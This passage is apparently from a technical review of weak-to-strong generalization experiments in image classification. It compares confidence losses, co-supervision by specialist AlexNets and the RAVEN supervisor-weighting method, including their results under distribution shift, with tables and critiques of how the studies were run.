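The supervisor's confidence has no effect on b, because the formula uses only the class that the supervisor ranks first. Burns and colleagues tested a filter that trained the student on only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. On text and chess, this helped when very few labels were better than guesses (at around 60 percent accuracy, for example), but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent. The filter looks unpromising for the ImageNet probes, since it would leave only two to eight photographs per class.

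### Results with the supervisor's labels alone

Guo and colleagues tested transfer learning on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 supervisor that had 80.36 percent accuracy. The student was a ViT-B pretrained with MAE, and they fine-tuned all of it for 100 epochs. The same network reached 83.53 percent with true labels. They did similar experiments on iNaturalist and on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

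The table shows accuracy for students that trained without true labels, with the PGR calculated from those accuracies in brackets. Plain distillation means ordinary training on the supervisor's soft labels. The CIFAR-100 row shows the pair with the largest gap, a MobileNet-V2 supervising a ResNet-50. The supervisor's accuracy on iNaturalist is calculated from the gain that the paper reports.

| Task | Supervisor (%) | Plain distillation (%) | Fixed weight (%) | AdaptConf (%) | Ceiling (%) |
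|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.36 | 82.32 (62) | 82.38 (64) | 82.51 (68) | 83.53 |
| iNaturalist | 67.42 | 71.57 (53) | 71.73 (55) | 71.99 (58) | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 73.32 (48) | 74.48 (56) | 74.67 (58) | 80.43 |

AdaptConf did best on all three tasks and with the other four pairs of networks that Guo and colleagues tested this way on CIFAR-100. It would be unlikely to beat the fixed weight in all seven comparisons if the two methods were equally good, but the margins are small. On ImageNet, AdaptConf correctly classified about 65 more of the 50,000 validation pictures than the fixed weight did.

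The best ImageNet student beat its supervisor by 2.15 points, and plain distillation alone gained 1.96 of those. The remaining 0.19 points look larger in PGR terms, where they add 6 points, because the supervisor and the ceiling are only 3.17 points apart. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Differences between methods are less noisy than that because all the methods use the same test images, but the ImageNet table has no error bars.

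AdaptConf's advantage over plain distillation tended to grow with the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.21 points for the smallest gap (4.80 points) and 1.35 for the largest (13.58 points). This makes sense, since a weaker supervisor gives the student more wrong labels to override. The fixed weight was slightly worse than plain distillation for the pair with the smallest gap. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern on text, where their confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the largest gap between models.

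Copying the supervisor more closely was much less successful. Guo and colleagues tried FitNet, which trains a student to imitate the supervisor's intermediate features, and RKD, which trains it to reproduce the supervisor's learned relationships between images. On ImageNet, these students reached 81.02 and 80.98 percent accuracy, for PGRs of only about 20 percent. A strong student apparently gains little from a weaker model's internal features.

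The ImageNet student was pretrained with MAE, but the experiment does not show whether elicitation needs well-separated classes, because fine-tuning on the full training set could change MAE's features and separate the classes better.

The CIFAR-100 experiments are even further from the AlexNet-to-DINO setup. The students apparently start with random weights, like the networks trained from scratch that the paper compares them with. A student with random weights has no knowledge of the classes for the supervisor's labels to elicit, so its advantage must come from its better architecture or from the labels themselves.

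### Did the supervisors label their own training images?

Those labels were probably better than the supervisors' test accuracies suggest. Guo and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for the supervisors to label. If the supervisors and students both used the standard training sets, the supervisors labelled images whose true labels they had already been trained on. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having AlexNet label ImageNet's validation images.

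The effect on PGR could be large. Suppose a supervisor labels 67 percent of new images correctly, but 85 percent of its own training images. A student trained on those same images would train on labels with 15 percent errors, but PGR would use the 67 percent figure, as if a third of the labels were wrong. Some of the apparent weak-to-strong gain would then come from true labels that the supervisor had memorised.

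The PGRs in the table are therefore probably too high and should not be compared with those from the AlexNet-to-DINO experiment. The comparison between methods is less affected, because every student learned from the same supervisor. The memorised labels may hide some of the benefit of the confidence losses, since they contain fewer mistakes for the student to reject.

Reporting the supervisor's accuracy on the images it labels would show how serious the problem is. Splitting the training set between supervisor and student, as in Burns and colleagues' text experiments, would avoid it.

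### Results that also use true labels

Many of the results in *Vision Superalignment* come from students trained on true labels as well as the supervisor's predictions. With both, the AdaptConf student reached 83.86 percent on ImageNet, compared with 83.53 percent for true labels alone. On iNaturalist, it reached 76.03 percent, compared with 75.28 percent. Results like these are the basis for the paper's claim that its method beats fine-tuning on the full labelled dataset.

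Putting the ImageNet result into the PGR formula would give 110 percent, but PGR is meant for students that never see the true labels. The experiment tests whether a weaker model's soft labels can add anything to correct labels. They might, because they contain information about which classes look alike. That could be useful to anyone who already has a labelled dataset.

One of these experiments shows how a confidence loss can protect a student from a weak supervisor. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with true labels alone reached 80.43 percent accuracy. Adding the predictions of the much weaker MobileNet-V2 through plain distillation reduced this to 78.64 percent. With a confidence loss, the student reached 80.75 percent using a fixed weight and 80.98 percent using AdaptConf. Guo and colleagues suggest that the student's own predictions reduce the bias from a poor supervisor.

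### The comparison with AlexNet and DINO

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested the same ideas in its ViT-B/8 re-run of the AlexNet-to-DINO experiment. The researchers used the original implementations of the auxiliary confidence loss and AdaptConf, so their AdaptConf result reflects the released code, even if the printed formula implies something different. They also tried *bootstrapping*, in which AlexNet teaches an intermediate model, which then teaches the final student.

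| Method | Student accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.83 | 0.10 | 61.0 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss (fixed weight) | 68.26 | 0.12 | 68.1 |
| AdaptConf | 67.88 | 0.04 | 65.9 |
| Bootstrapping | 65.72 | 0.08 | 55.4 |

AlexNet labelled photographs from outside its training set, so the comparison avoids the problem of memorised labels. It is the better evidence that a confidence loss can help an image classifier learn from a weak supervisor.

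The fixed weight gained 1.43 points over plain training and AdaptConf gained 1.05, the reverse of their order in Guo and colleagues' experiments. AdaptConf's printed formula may explain this. Compared with a fixed weight of 0.5, it reduces the student's influence only when the two models disagree. A good ImageNet student should disagree with AlexNet often, because AlexNet is wrong about 45 percent of the photographs. A supervisor that is 80 percent accurate makes fewer mistakes for the student to reject, so reducing the student's influence does less harm. But the two studies also differ in their networks, training procedures and tuning, so the reversal may have another cause.

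The 0.38-point difference between the two methods is also rather small. If the test set held 10,000 photographs, as in the original experiment, the difference is 38 photographs. If one student is right and the other wrong on 4 percent of the photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so a new set of photographs could plausibly reverse the order. The standard deviations in the table probably don't include variation from the choice of test photographs. The advantage of both methods over plain training is more certain.

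It is less clear how the fixed-weight loss worked with 1,000 classes. The original implementation was for two-class tasks, so the researchers must have adapted it, but they do not mention the balancing threshold in their description of the method. They may have used the student's top class, as Guo and colleagues did in their version.

It is also unclear whether the student's own judgement produced the gain. Blending any hard label into AlexNet's soft label makes the soft label sharper, and sharper labels might help by themselves. A simple control would train a student on AlexNet's soft label blended with AlexNet's own hard label in the same proportion. If that student also reached about 68 percent, the improvement would have little to do with rejecting AlexNet's mistakes. Counting how often each student repeats those mistakes would be a more direct check.

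Bootstrapping was the only one of the three methods that did worse than plain training. The researchers trained a probe on DINO's ResNet-50 with AlexNet's labels, had it relabel the same photographs, and trained the ViT-B/8 student on the new labels. Judging by the ResNet-50 re-run, the intermediate model's labels were more accurate than AlexNet's, but the student did worse with them.

The two DINO networks may be too similar. They learned from the same photographs with the same method, so the ViT-B/8 student can probably reproduce the ResNet-50's mistakes more easily than AlexNet's. Dong and colleagues' theory predicts a smaller gain when the supervisor and student share more features. Relabelling the photographs that the ResNet-50 probe was trained on may also have hurt the result, because the probe, with its two million weights, had already fitted some of AlexNet's mistakes on them. Giving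 each stage its own photographs would remove this second problem, and using an intermediate model with different pretraining would test whether similarity reduced the gain.

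## Do several specialist supervisors teach better than one generalist?

The confidence losses are designed to get more out of one AlexNet's labels without changing them. Liu and Alahi proposed *co-supervised learning* in February 2024 to improve the labels themselves. The method uses several weak supervisors, each trained for one part of the task, and chooses one of them to label each photograph.

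The idea of using several specialists comes from the way people divide expertise. Liu and Alahi argue that the human supervisors of a superhuman system can hardly be improved, but specialists in many fields already exist. Each specialist may be far less capable than the system, but together they may know a great deal about the task.

It is hard to decide which specialist's label to use for each example. A majority vote works only when most supervisors are right, so it fails when just one has the relevant expertise. Mixture-of-experts networks also divide work among specialists, but they usually use true labels to train a router that decides where to send each example. Weak-to-strong training has no true labels, so Liu and Alahi use the student as the router.

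### The procedure

The supervisors form a hierarchy. A generalist covers the whole task, two or more specialists share it at the next level, and a larger number of narrower specialists share it at the level after that. Training goes as follows:

1. The student trains on the generalist's labels, as in the plain experiment.
2. Every specialist at the next level labels every photograph.
3. For each photograph, the procedure chooses the specialist whose output best matches the student's current answer.
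4. Two agreement checks remove doubtful labels.
5. The student trains again on the remaining labels.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat with the next, narrower set of specialists.

In step 3, the procedure chooses the specialist z with the highest value of

p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z)

where x is the photograph and ŷ is the student's current answer. The first factor is the probability that the photograph belongs to specialist z's field, which a separate classifier could estimate. Liu and Alahi also allow it to be equal for all specialists, and then only the second factor matters. This is the probability that specialist z gives to the student's answer.

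The chosen specialist's prediction becomes the label and can differ from the student's answer. For example, a student may recognise that a photograph shows a dog without identifying the breed, which the dog specialist can supply.

Liu and Alahi compare the procedure to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for estimating two connected unknowns. Here the unknowns are the right class and the right specialist. Knowing either would make the other easier to find, so the procedure alternates between them, using its latest estimate of one to improve its estimate of the other.

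The agreement checks in step 4 use an extra model for each specialist, called a local student. The first compares the specialist's label with the local student's prediction, and the second compares the local student's prediction with the main student's. Both use the paper's "top-3 class agreement", which presumably means one model's answer must be among the other's three most probable classes.

A more common filter removes a fixed share of the labels, starting with those that differ most from the student's predictions. This requires estimating how many labels are wrong. Liu and Alahi found that existing estimation methods did not match what they observed in weak-to-strong training, because those methods assume that the models or the examples are independent.

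The top-3 rule avoids the estimate, but it can also remove correct labels. If the student ranks the right class fourth or lower, a correct label may fail the checks, even though it would have taught the student more than a label the student already nearly agreed with.

### One photograph and two specialists

For ImageNet, Liu and Alahi divided the 1,000 classes among the specialists. The scripts in *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition* split them by class number, so with four specialists the first covers classes 0 to 249 and the second covers 250 to 499. In ImageNet's standard numbering, the malamute is class 249 and the Siberian husky is class 250, so these two very similar-looking breeds go to different specialists.

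Suppose the photograph shows a malamute. Each specialist gives probabilities only to its own classes, and these are the relevant ones (the numbers are invented):

| Specialist | Eskimo dog | Malamute | Siberian husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 0 to 249 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Classes 250 to 499 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

If the student's current answer is "Eskimo dog", the first specialist gives that answer a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it zero, so the procedure chooses the first specialist, whose top class is "malamute". The student's answer is wrong but in the right block of classes, so the specialist can correct it.

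If the student's answer is "Siberian husky", the procedure chooses the second specialist, which cannot output "malamute". The label becomes "Siberian husky", and the first specialist's correct label goes unused. The agreement checks are unlikely to help, because the main student already ranks "Siberian husky" first, and a local student trained on the second specialist's labels has probably learned to do the same. Even a failed check would only remove the wrong label, not replace it with the right one.

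Narrower specialists do not solve the problem. With eight specialists, the malamute is in the block of classes 125 to 249 and the Siberian husky is in the block 250 to 374, so a student that still answers "Siberian husky" for a malamute gets the same wrong label.

The student can correct its mistake on this photograph only if training on other photographs changes its answer. If it initially puts most malamutes in the right block, those photographs get good labels, and after retraining the student may classify this one correctly too. If it initially mistakes most malamutes for huskies, each round reinforces the mistake, as the auxiliary confidence loss would.

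### ImageNet with up to eight specialists

Liu and Alahi used 2 specialists covering 500 classes each, then 4 covering 250 each, then 8 covering 125 each. With the generalist, that makes 15 supervisors. All of them used PyTorch's AlexNet for features, with a new linear classifier trained for one epoch. The student was a linear probe on DINOv2's ViT-B/14, trained on 40,000 validation photographs and tested on 10,000. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

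When an oracle that knows the true class always chose the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the group's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, or more than 15 points from one supervisor to eight. When the student chose instead, the specialists achieved about two thirds of that improvement, or roughly 10 points or more. Accuracy was still rising at eight specialists.

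The oracle result is weaker evidence of expertise than it seems, because choosing the right block rules out every class outside it, which makes the specialist's task easier however little the specialist has learned. With 1,000 specialists covering one class each, the oracle would get every photograph right, even though each specialist could give only one answer.

The student also narrows the options when it uses DINOv2's features to choose a specialist. Some of these choices are easy. ImageNet's 398 animal classes are numbered 0 to 397, so with two specialists, one covers all the animals and about a hundred other classes, while the other covers no animals. A DINOv2 student should rarely confuse an animal with furniture. But the whippet and the Italian greyhound are classes 172 and 171, so the same specialist covers both at every level and still has to tell them apart.

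Liu and Alahi do not report a simple control that would show whether the specialists are necessary. For each photograph, the experimenter would take the generalist AlexNet's probabilities, delete the classes outside the block the student chose, and use the most probable remaining class as the label. If these labels were as accurate as the specialists', the improvement would come from combining AlexNet's predictions with the student's, and one supervisor would be enough.

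The specialists may also have done better because they trained more on each class. The paper describes one epoch, in which the generalist and the specialist for a given class would each train on that class's photographs once. But the scripts load a checkpoint from iteration 1,000 for every supervisor, and the training script sets a batch size of 256. At that point the generalist would have trained on 256,000 photographs, or about 256 per class. After as many iterations on only its own 125 classes, a specialist would have trained on about 2,048 per class, counting repeats. If the published experiment worked this way, some of the specialists' higher accuracy came from extra training.

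### Better labels or better generalization?

Liu and Alahi report that a student trained with eight specialists and the agreement checks beat the single-supervisor baseline by "more than 15% in performance gap recovery", with both hard and soft labels. Removing doubtful labels helped in every setting they tested.

Soft labels can be useful in themselves because they contain information about similar classes. Hard labels leave that information out, so the hard-label result means it cannot explain the whole gain.

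The wording leaves it unclear whether 15 percent means percentage points or a relative gain. From a baseline PGR of 37.5 percent, a gain of 15 points would give 52.5 percent, while a relative gain of 15 percent would give about 43. Points seem the more natural reading for two PGRs plotted side by side, but papers in this field use both. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, for example, describes a rise in PGR from 10.39 to 16.09 percent as a 55 percent improvement.

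PGR also needs a single supervisor accuracy, and it is unclear what this should be when there are 15 supervisors. Suppose the generalist is right 40 percent of the time, the plain student 55 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. Suppose also that the specialists' combined labels are 50 percent accurate and raise the student to 61 percent. The three possible calculations are

Plain student, compared with the generalist: (55 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 37.5 percent

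Co-supervised student, compared with the generalist: (61 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 52.5 percent

Co-supervised student, compared with its own labels: (61 − 50) / (80 − 50) ≈ 37 percent

Co-supervision adds 15 points of PGR when the generalist is the baseline, but nothing when the baseline is the labels the student actually trained on. In this example the student became more accurate because its labels did, and it recovered about the same share of the gap between its labels and the ceiling as before.

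These numbers are invented, apart from the 10-point rise in label accuracy, which is close to Liu and Alahi's result. As the example shows, a large gain in PGR can come entirely from better supervision. Better supervision probably accounts for at least part of the published gain, since the specialists trained on true labels and the experimenters had divided the classes among them in advance. Liu and Alahi say that the supervisors' greater collective capability contributes directly to the student's improvement.

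It still makes sense to use better supervisors if they are available, and the student helps to improve the labels by choosing between specialists. But to measure how far a student can surpass its supervision, it should be compared with a student trained in the ordinary way on equally accurate labels. The experimenter could produce those labels by training AlexNet for longer, until its accuracy matched that of the specialists' combined labels.

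Human expertise also doesn't divide as neatly as ImageNet classes. The eight specialists cover every class exactly once, so the correct label always falls within one specialist's field. A superhuman system, however, could do work that no human specialist understands, and the procedure would still choose whichever specialist agreed with it most. The agreement checks are meant to remove the resulting labels, but they fail if the specialist and the system make the same mistake.

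### Pictures in six styles

Liu and Alahi's second experiment divided the task by style. DomainNet contains pictures of the same kinds of objects in six styles: clip art, quick drawings, sketches, infographics, paintings and photographs. At the first level, one AlexNet specialised in clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and the other specialised in the remaining three. At the second level, each style had its own specialist. The student trained on 80,000 pictures, and the test used another 20,000.

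With six specialists and the agreement checks, the paper reports a PGR gain of 17 percent for hard labels and 14 percent for soft labels, again without specifying whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The improvement from two specialists to six was especially large with the checks. Liu and Alahi conclude that adding supervisors improves the labels and provides more information for finding the bad ones.

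The DomainNet experiment is better evidence for specialisation than the ImageNet one. Every DomainNet specialist can label every kind of object, so choosing a specialist doesn't rule out any answers. An oracle given only a picture's style would gain accuracy only if the specialists were better at their own styles. A wrong choice is also less serious, because a sketch specialist can still label a quick drawing of a dog as "dog", whereas the wrong ImageNet specialist cannot give the correct answer.

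However, if the first factor in the formula is equal for every specialist, the procedure chooses a specialist only by agreement with the student's answer, not by style. Suppose the student mislabels a quick drawing of a dog as a cat. The quick-drawing specialist gives "dog" 0.70 and "cat" 0.20, while the photograph specialist, which has never trained on drawings, gives "cat" 0.60. The procedure then chooses the photograph specialist because it makes the same mistake as the student.

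The risk grows with the number of specialists, because at least one of them is then more likely to agree with the student's current prediction. The labels then move towards the student's predictions, much as they do with a confidence loss. Some of the gain from six specialists could come from this effect, which would help if the student was already right more often than its supervisors.

An experimenter could remedy this by training a classifier to recognise style, using the style labels that come with the specialists' training pictures, and making its output the first factor in the formula. Even a weak model can easily tell a quick drawing from a photograph. Comparing this version with one that ignores style would show how much of the gain depends on matching pictures to the right specialist.

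### A comparison on ImageNet in 2025

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, compared co-supervision with other ways of using several supervisors. The other methods averaged the supervisors' probabilities, combined them with a Bayesian method, or learned during training how much weight to give each supervisor. The paper's ImageNet test used the same ViT-B/8 student as its re-run of the AlexNet-to-DINO experiment.

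| Method | Supervisors | Student accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 66.83 | 0.10 | 61.0 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 1 | 68.26 | 0.12 | 68.1 |
| Simple average | 3 | 67.11 | 0.20 | 62.0 |
| Bayesian combination | 3 | 49.98 | 0.06 | −24.0 |
| Learned weighting | 3 | 67.90 | 0.11 | 66.3 |
| Learned weighting | 7 | 68.35 | 0.04 | 68.6 |
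| Co-supervision | 7 | 68.60 | 0.24 | 69.5 |

Co-supervision had the highest accuracy, 1.77 points above plain training. But it beat learned weighting with seven supervisors by only 0.25 points, or 25 photographs if the test set held 10,000, so the two methods are effectively tied.

The auxiliary confidence loss reached 68.26 percent with a single AlexNet, only 0.34 points less than co-supervision with seven. On this task, adding six supervisors therefore helped the student little more than using its own predictions did.

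Having more supervisors did not help much by itself either. Averaging three AlexNets improved plain training by only 0.28 points. Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between supervisors, and these AlexNets differed only in their retrained final layers.

It is also doubtful whether the seven co-supervisors were specialists. The paper explains how it divided its other datasets, for example by hospital or camera location, but gives no division for ImageNet. The supervisors also appear to have been almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary AlexNet in this paper. With the student at 68.60 percent and the ceiling at 74.49 percent, a PGR of 69.54 percent implies that the supervisors' accuracy was about 55 percent.

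A hierarchy of seven supervisors, with one generalist, two specialists for 500 classes each and four for 250 classes each, could not have averaged 55 percent on the full test. A specialist for 250 classes can classify at most a quarter of the test photographs correctly, so the seven would average about 36 percent at best. Either the researchers calculated this PGR from the generalist's accuracy alone, or all seven supervisors were ordinary AlexNets with different random starting points.

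If the supervisors were ordinary AlexNets, the result would show that a student can gain nearly two points by choosing, for each photograph, whichever of several similar supervisors agrees most with the student. It would not test specialisation, but it would fit the suspicion that co-supervision works partly as another form of confidence loss.

The re-test also trained its supervisors' final layers for 20 epochs, instead of one as in Liu and Alahi's experiment, so the gap between supervisors and student was smaller than the one co-supervision was designed for. The description of its procedure includes choosing the best-matching supervisor but not the agreement checks, which improved every result in the original paper. Liu and Alahi's full method might therefore do better than 68.60 percent, especially with weaker supervisors.

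Co-supervision did much worse when the same researchers replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18 or SqueezeNet, two other convnets. They averaged PGR over several tasks, including some with images unlike those the supervisors had trained on.

| Supervisor and student | One supervisor, plain training: PGR (%) | Seven supervisors, co-supervision: PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DINO ViT-S/8 | 20.24 | 9.47 |
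| ResNet-18, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 27.39 | 11.61 |
| SqueezeNet, DINO ViT-S/8 | 14.22 | 1.53 |
| SqueezeNet, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 14.26 | 0.99 |

One possible reason is that each specialist trains on only part of the data. A specialist for a few camera locations has fewer animal images to learn from than a generalist, so it may become a worse classifier overall. Dividing the training data helps only if the benefit of a narrower task outweighs the loss of examples.

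Liu and Alahi tested only images and left open whether co-supervision would work for language. The re-test includes a small trial on Amazon reviews, with three language models as supervisors and no change in the type of review. Co-supervision gave PGRs of 14 and 50 percent for two families of models, compared with 31 and 53 percent for plain training with one supervisor. The supervisors were within two points of the ceiling, so co-supervision lowered accuracy by only 0.26 and 0.05 points, but there was no sign of a benefit.

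## What happens when the supervisor labels unfamiliar images?

In the original experiment, AlexNet labelled new photographs from the same collection as its training photographs. People sometimes have to judge less familiar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of imaging and misreads scans from a different machine. Most of the paper is about *distribution shift*, a difference between the images a supervisor learned from and the images it has to label.

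The design changes only the source of the images. AlexNet trains on true labels for one set of images, such as pictures from one group of wildlife cameras. It then labels pictures from a second group, and a linear probe on DINO's ViT-B/8 trains on those labels. The test uses other pictures from the second group. The ceiling probe also trains on the student's pictures, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling reflects both AlexNet's weaker features and its lack of training on pictures from the second group.

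### Damaged photographs

The researchers first tried ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 19 ways. Here the student was DINO's ResNet-50. They ran one version with PyTorch's AlexNet as the supervisor and another with five AlexNets whose final layers they had retrained, then averaged the two. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Damage | PyTorch AlexNet accuracy (%) | PGR, PyTorch AlexNet (%) | PGR, retrained AlexNets (%) | Average PGR (%) |
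|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated colours | 45.72 | 44.4 | 20.9 | 32.7 |
| Brightness | 42.70 | 39.6 | 16.9 | 28.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 40.18 | 19.6 | −1.3 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 13.64 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 11.54 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| JPEG compression | 37.66 | 9.6 | −4.4 | 2.6 |
| Pixelation | 29.06 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Contrast | 9.18 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Spatter | 23.08 | 3.0 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
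| Snow | 12.52 | 1.6 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Fog | 13.86 | 1.9 | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Speckle noise | 8.58 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Motion blur | 16.00 | 1.6 | −3.8 | −1.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.06 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Shot noise | 5.22 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Impulse noise | 4.18 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Zoom blur | 19.22 | 1.0 | −5.4 | −2.2 |
| Frost | 10.68 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −3.0 |
| Glass blur | 10.68 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −8.4 |

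The student scored below its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage: all four kinds of noise, three of the five blurs, and snow, fog, frost and spatter. Its gain over the supervisor was sizeable in both versions only for changes in colour and brightness, and even there PGR was far below the 74 percent for undamaged photographs.

The count of 11 is uncertain. The student failed on six kinds of damage with PyTorch's AlexNet and on 14 with the retrained AlexNets, and several averages are very close to zero. For fog with the retrained AlexNets, the paper reports a slightly higher accuracy for the student than for the supervisor (14.04 against 13.92 percent) but a negative PGR, which is inconsistent. If the accuracies are right, the count is 10.

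The students did not fall far. The largest drop in the second version was on glass blur, from 9.56 to 7.82 percent. But the labels elicited very little of the students' ability. On photographs with Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 probe reached only around 4 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels. It reached about 40 percent with true labels, so its features still contained a lot of information about the classes.

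A supervisor this weak can still teach the student a class if its errors are scattered across many labels, but noise may push AlexNet towards the same few labels for every image. Counting how often AlexNet gave each label would test this. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the student did slightly better on low-contrast images, where AlexNet was right 9 percent of the time, than on zoom-blurred images, where it was right 19 percent of the time.

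### New cameras, hospitals and years

Artificial damage is a rather extreme test, so the researchers also used three datasets with natural shifts. iWildCam contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, and the supervisor has to label pictures from new camera sites. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images that may or may not show cancer, and the new images come from other hospitals. FMoW, a collection of satellite images sorted by land use, has new images from different years. The table gives averages over ten experiments, with the ImageNet re-run for comparison. (The PGRs differ a little from what the average accuracies imply.)

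| Task | Supervisor (%) | Plain student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new sites | 43.83 | 46.82 | 94.76 | 4.2 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 66.90 | 67.83 | 97.93 | 2.5 |
| FMoW, new years | 26.18 | 25.68 | 59.72 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90 | 66.83 | 74.49 | 61.0 |

On FMoW the student was half a point worse than its supervisor. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the supervisors and 1.4 for the students), so it is safer to conclude that the student failed to improve than that training made it worse.

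The low PGRs are partly due to very high ceilings. The researchers divided the new images at random, using 70 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for the test. The ceiling probe on iWildCam therefore learned from true labels for pictures taken by the same cameras as the test pictures. A fixed camera photographs the same scene repeatedly, often with the same animals, which may be why the ceiling is almost 95 percent. An outside supervisor could not have learned those scenes. But the student's gains over its supervisor were also smaller in accuracy alone, at most 3 points on the shifted datasets compared with 11.9 points on ImageNet.

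The confidence losses helped little. Average PGR rose from 1.8 percent with plain training to 2.8 percent with the fixed-weight loss and 2.4 percent with AdaptConf. On FMoW, the fixed-weight loss reduced accuracy to 24.75 percent. This makes sense, because giving weight to a student's own predictions helps only if they are better than the labels. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model was the best method with a single supervisor, with an average PGR of 6.7 percent, although it had done worse than plain training on ImageNet.

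### Learning which supervisor to trust

AlexNets that seem equally good on familiar images can differ a lot on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained several with different random seeds, and their accuracies on images like their training images were within about 2 points of each other. On the new images, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.6 points for iWildCam and 5.2 for Camelyon17, compared with 0.8 on ImageNet. Knowing which AlexNet is most accurate on the new images would help, but measuring this directly requires true labels.

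The researchers' solution is RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), the method behind the "learned weighting" results in the earlier ImageNet comparison. It works as follows:

1. Train three or more AlexNets that differ in their random seeds.
2. Find the new images on which all of them choose the same class.
3. Train the student on those images only, using the simple average of the supervisors' probabilities as the label. This warm-up takes 10, 20 or 50 percent of the training.
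4. Switch to all the images and give each supervisor a weight, equal at first. The label for an image is now the weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities.
5. After each batch, change both the student and the weights slightly, in whatever direction reduces the student's cross-entropy loss.
6. Raise any weight that has fallen below a tiny minimum, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

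The AlexNets themselves never change. Apart from the student's probe, RAVEN with three supervisors learns only three numbers.

Step 5 has an obvious weakness. Let θᵢ be the weight of supervisor i. For a student that stays fixed, the loss is

loss = Σ θᵢ Cᵢ, where Cᵢ = −average over images of Σₖ pᵢₖ log qₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the probability that supervisor i assigns to class k, and qₖ is the student's probability for that class. The loss is a weighted average of the Cᵢ and does not use the true labels. It is lowest when all the weight goes to the supervisor with the smallest Cᵢ, which is the one whose labels the student already predicts best.

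Suppose a picture shows a wild boar, but the student gives "deer" a probability of 0.8 and "boar" 0.2. The three supervisors give these probabilities (all the numbers are invented):

| Supervisor | Deer | Boar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.47 |

Supervisor C is right but has the highest loss. With equal weights at the start and an exaggerated learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the weights of A, B and C to about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The probability of "deer" in the combined label rises from 0.53 to 0.59. The student's next update uses this label, which is now closer to the student's mistake, so the student and supervisor A can drift towards each other while the loss falls. Supervisor A also gains weight relative to B, although both choose "deer", because A is more confident, so RAVEN can give more weight to overconfident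 supervisors.

The danger is greatest at the start, when the student's classifier is almost random and may resemble one of the supervisors by chance. The warm-up is meant to prevent this. During the warm-up, the weights are fixed and the supervisors agree on the class of every image, so the student learns what they have in common. When the weights start to change, the supervisor closest to that consensus has the lowest loss.

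This favours the best supervisor only if the consensus is close to that supervisor's predictions. The researchers assume both this and a very confident best supervisor in their theoretical analysis, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If two AlexNets call most night-time pictures "empty" and only the third recognises the animals, the third will disagree with the consensus and be given less weight.

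The best supervisor usually had the highest weight by the end of training, and on FMoW it always did. But the cases in which RAVEN picked the wrong supervisor were those in which the supervisors' accuracies differed most, which is when the choice matters most. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.9 points in these cases and 3.4 points in the others.

### How much the weighting adds

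The researchers also tested RAVEN with some of its parts removed. All the versions below the first row use three supervisors.

| Version | iWildCam PGR (%) | Camelyon17 PGR (%) | FMoW PGR (%) | Average PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, plain training | 4.21 | 2.47 | −1.26 | 1.80 |
| Simple average | 9.73 | 17.13 | 4.31 | 10.39 |
| Simple average, with warm-up | 10.11 | 17.24 | 4.67 | 10.67 |
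| Learned weights, no warm-up | 14.79 | 17.32 | 10.74 | 14.28 |
| Learned weights, with warm-up (RAVEN) | 16.25 | 21.95 | 10.06 | 16.09 |

More than half of the improvement over plain training comes from averaging three AlexNets. Learned weights add about 4 points of PGR, and the warm-up adds nearly 2 more. Training without the warm-up still reached 14.28 percent, so the shortcut evidently does not ruin it.

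The benefit of the warm-up is also uncertain. It raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, while RAVEN's accuracy on each dataset had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points between runs. But another variant supports the researchers' explanation. When they let the weights change during the warm-up too, average PGR fell to 12.85 percent, below the version with no warm-up. The exception was Camelyon17, where this variant did better than RAVEN.

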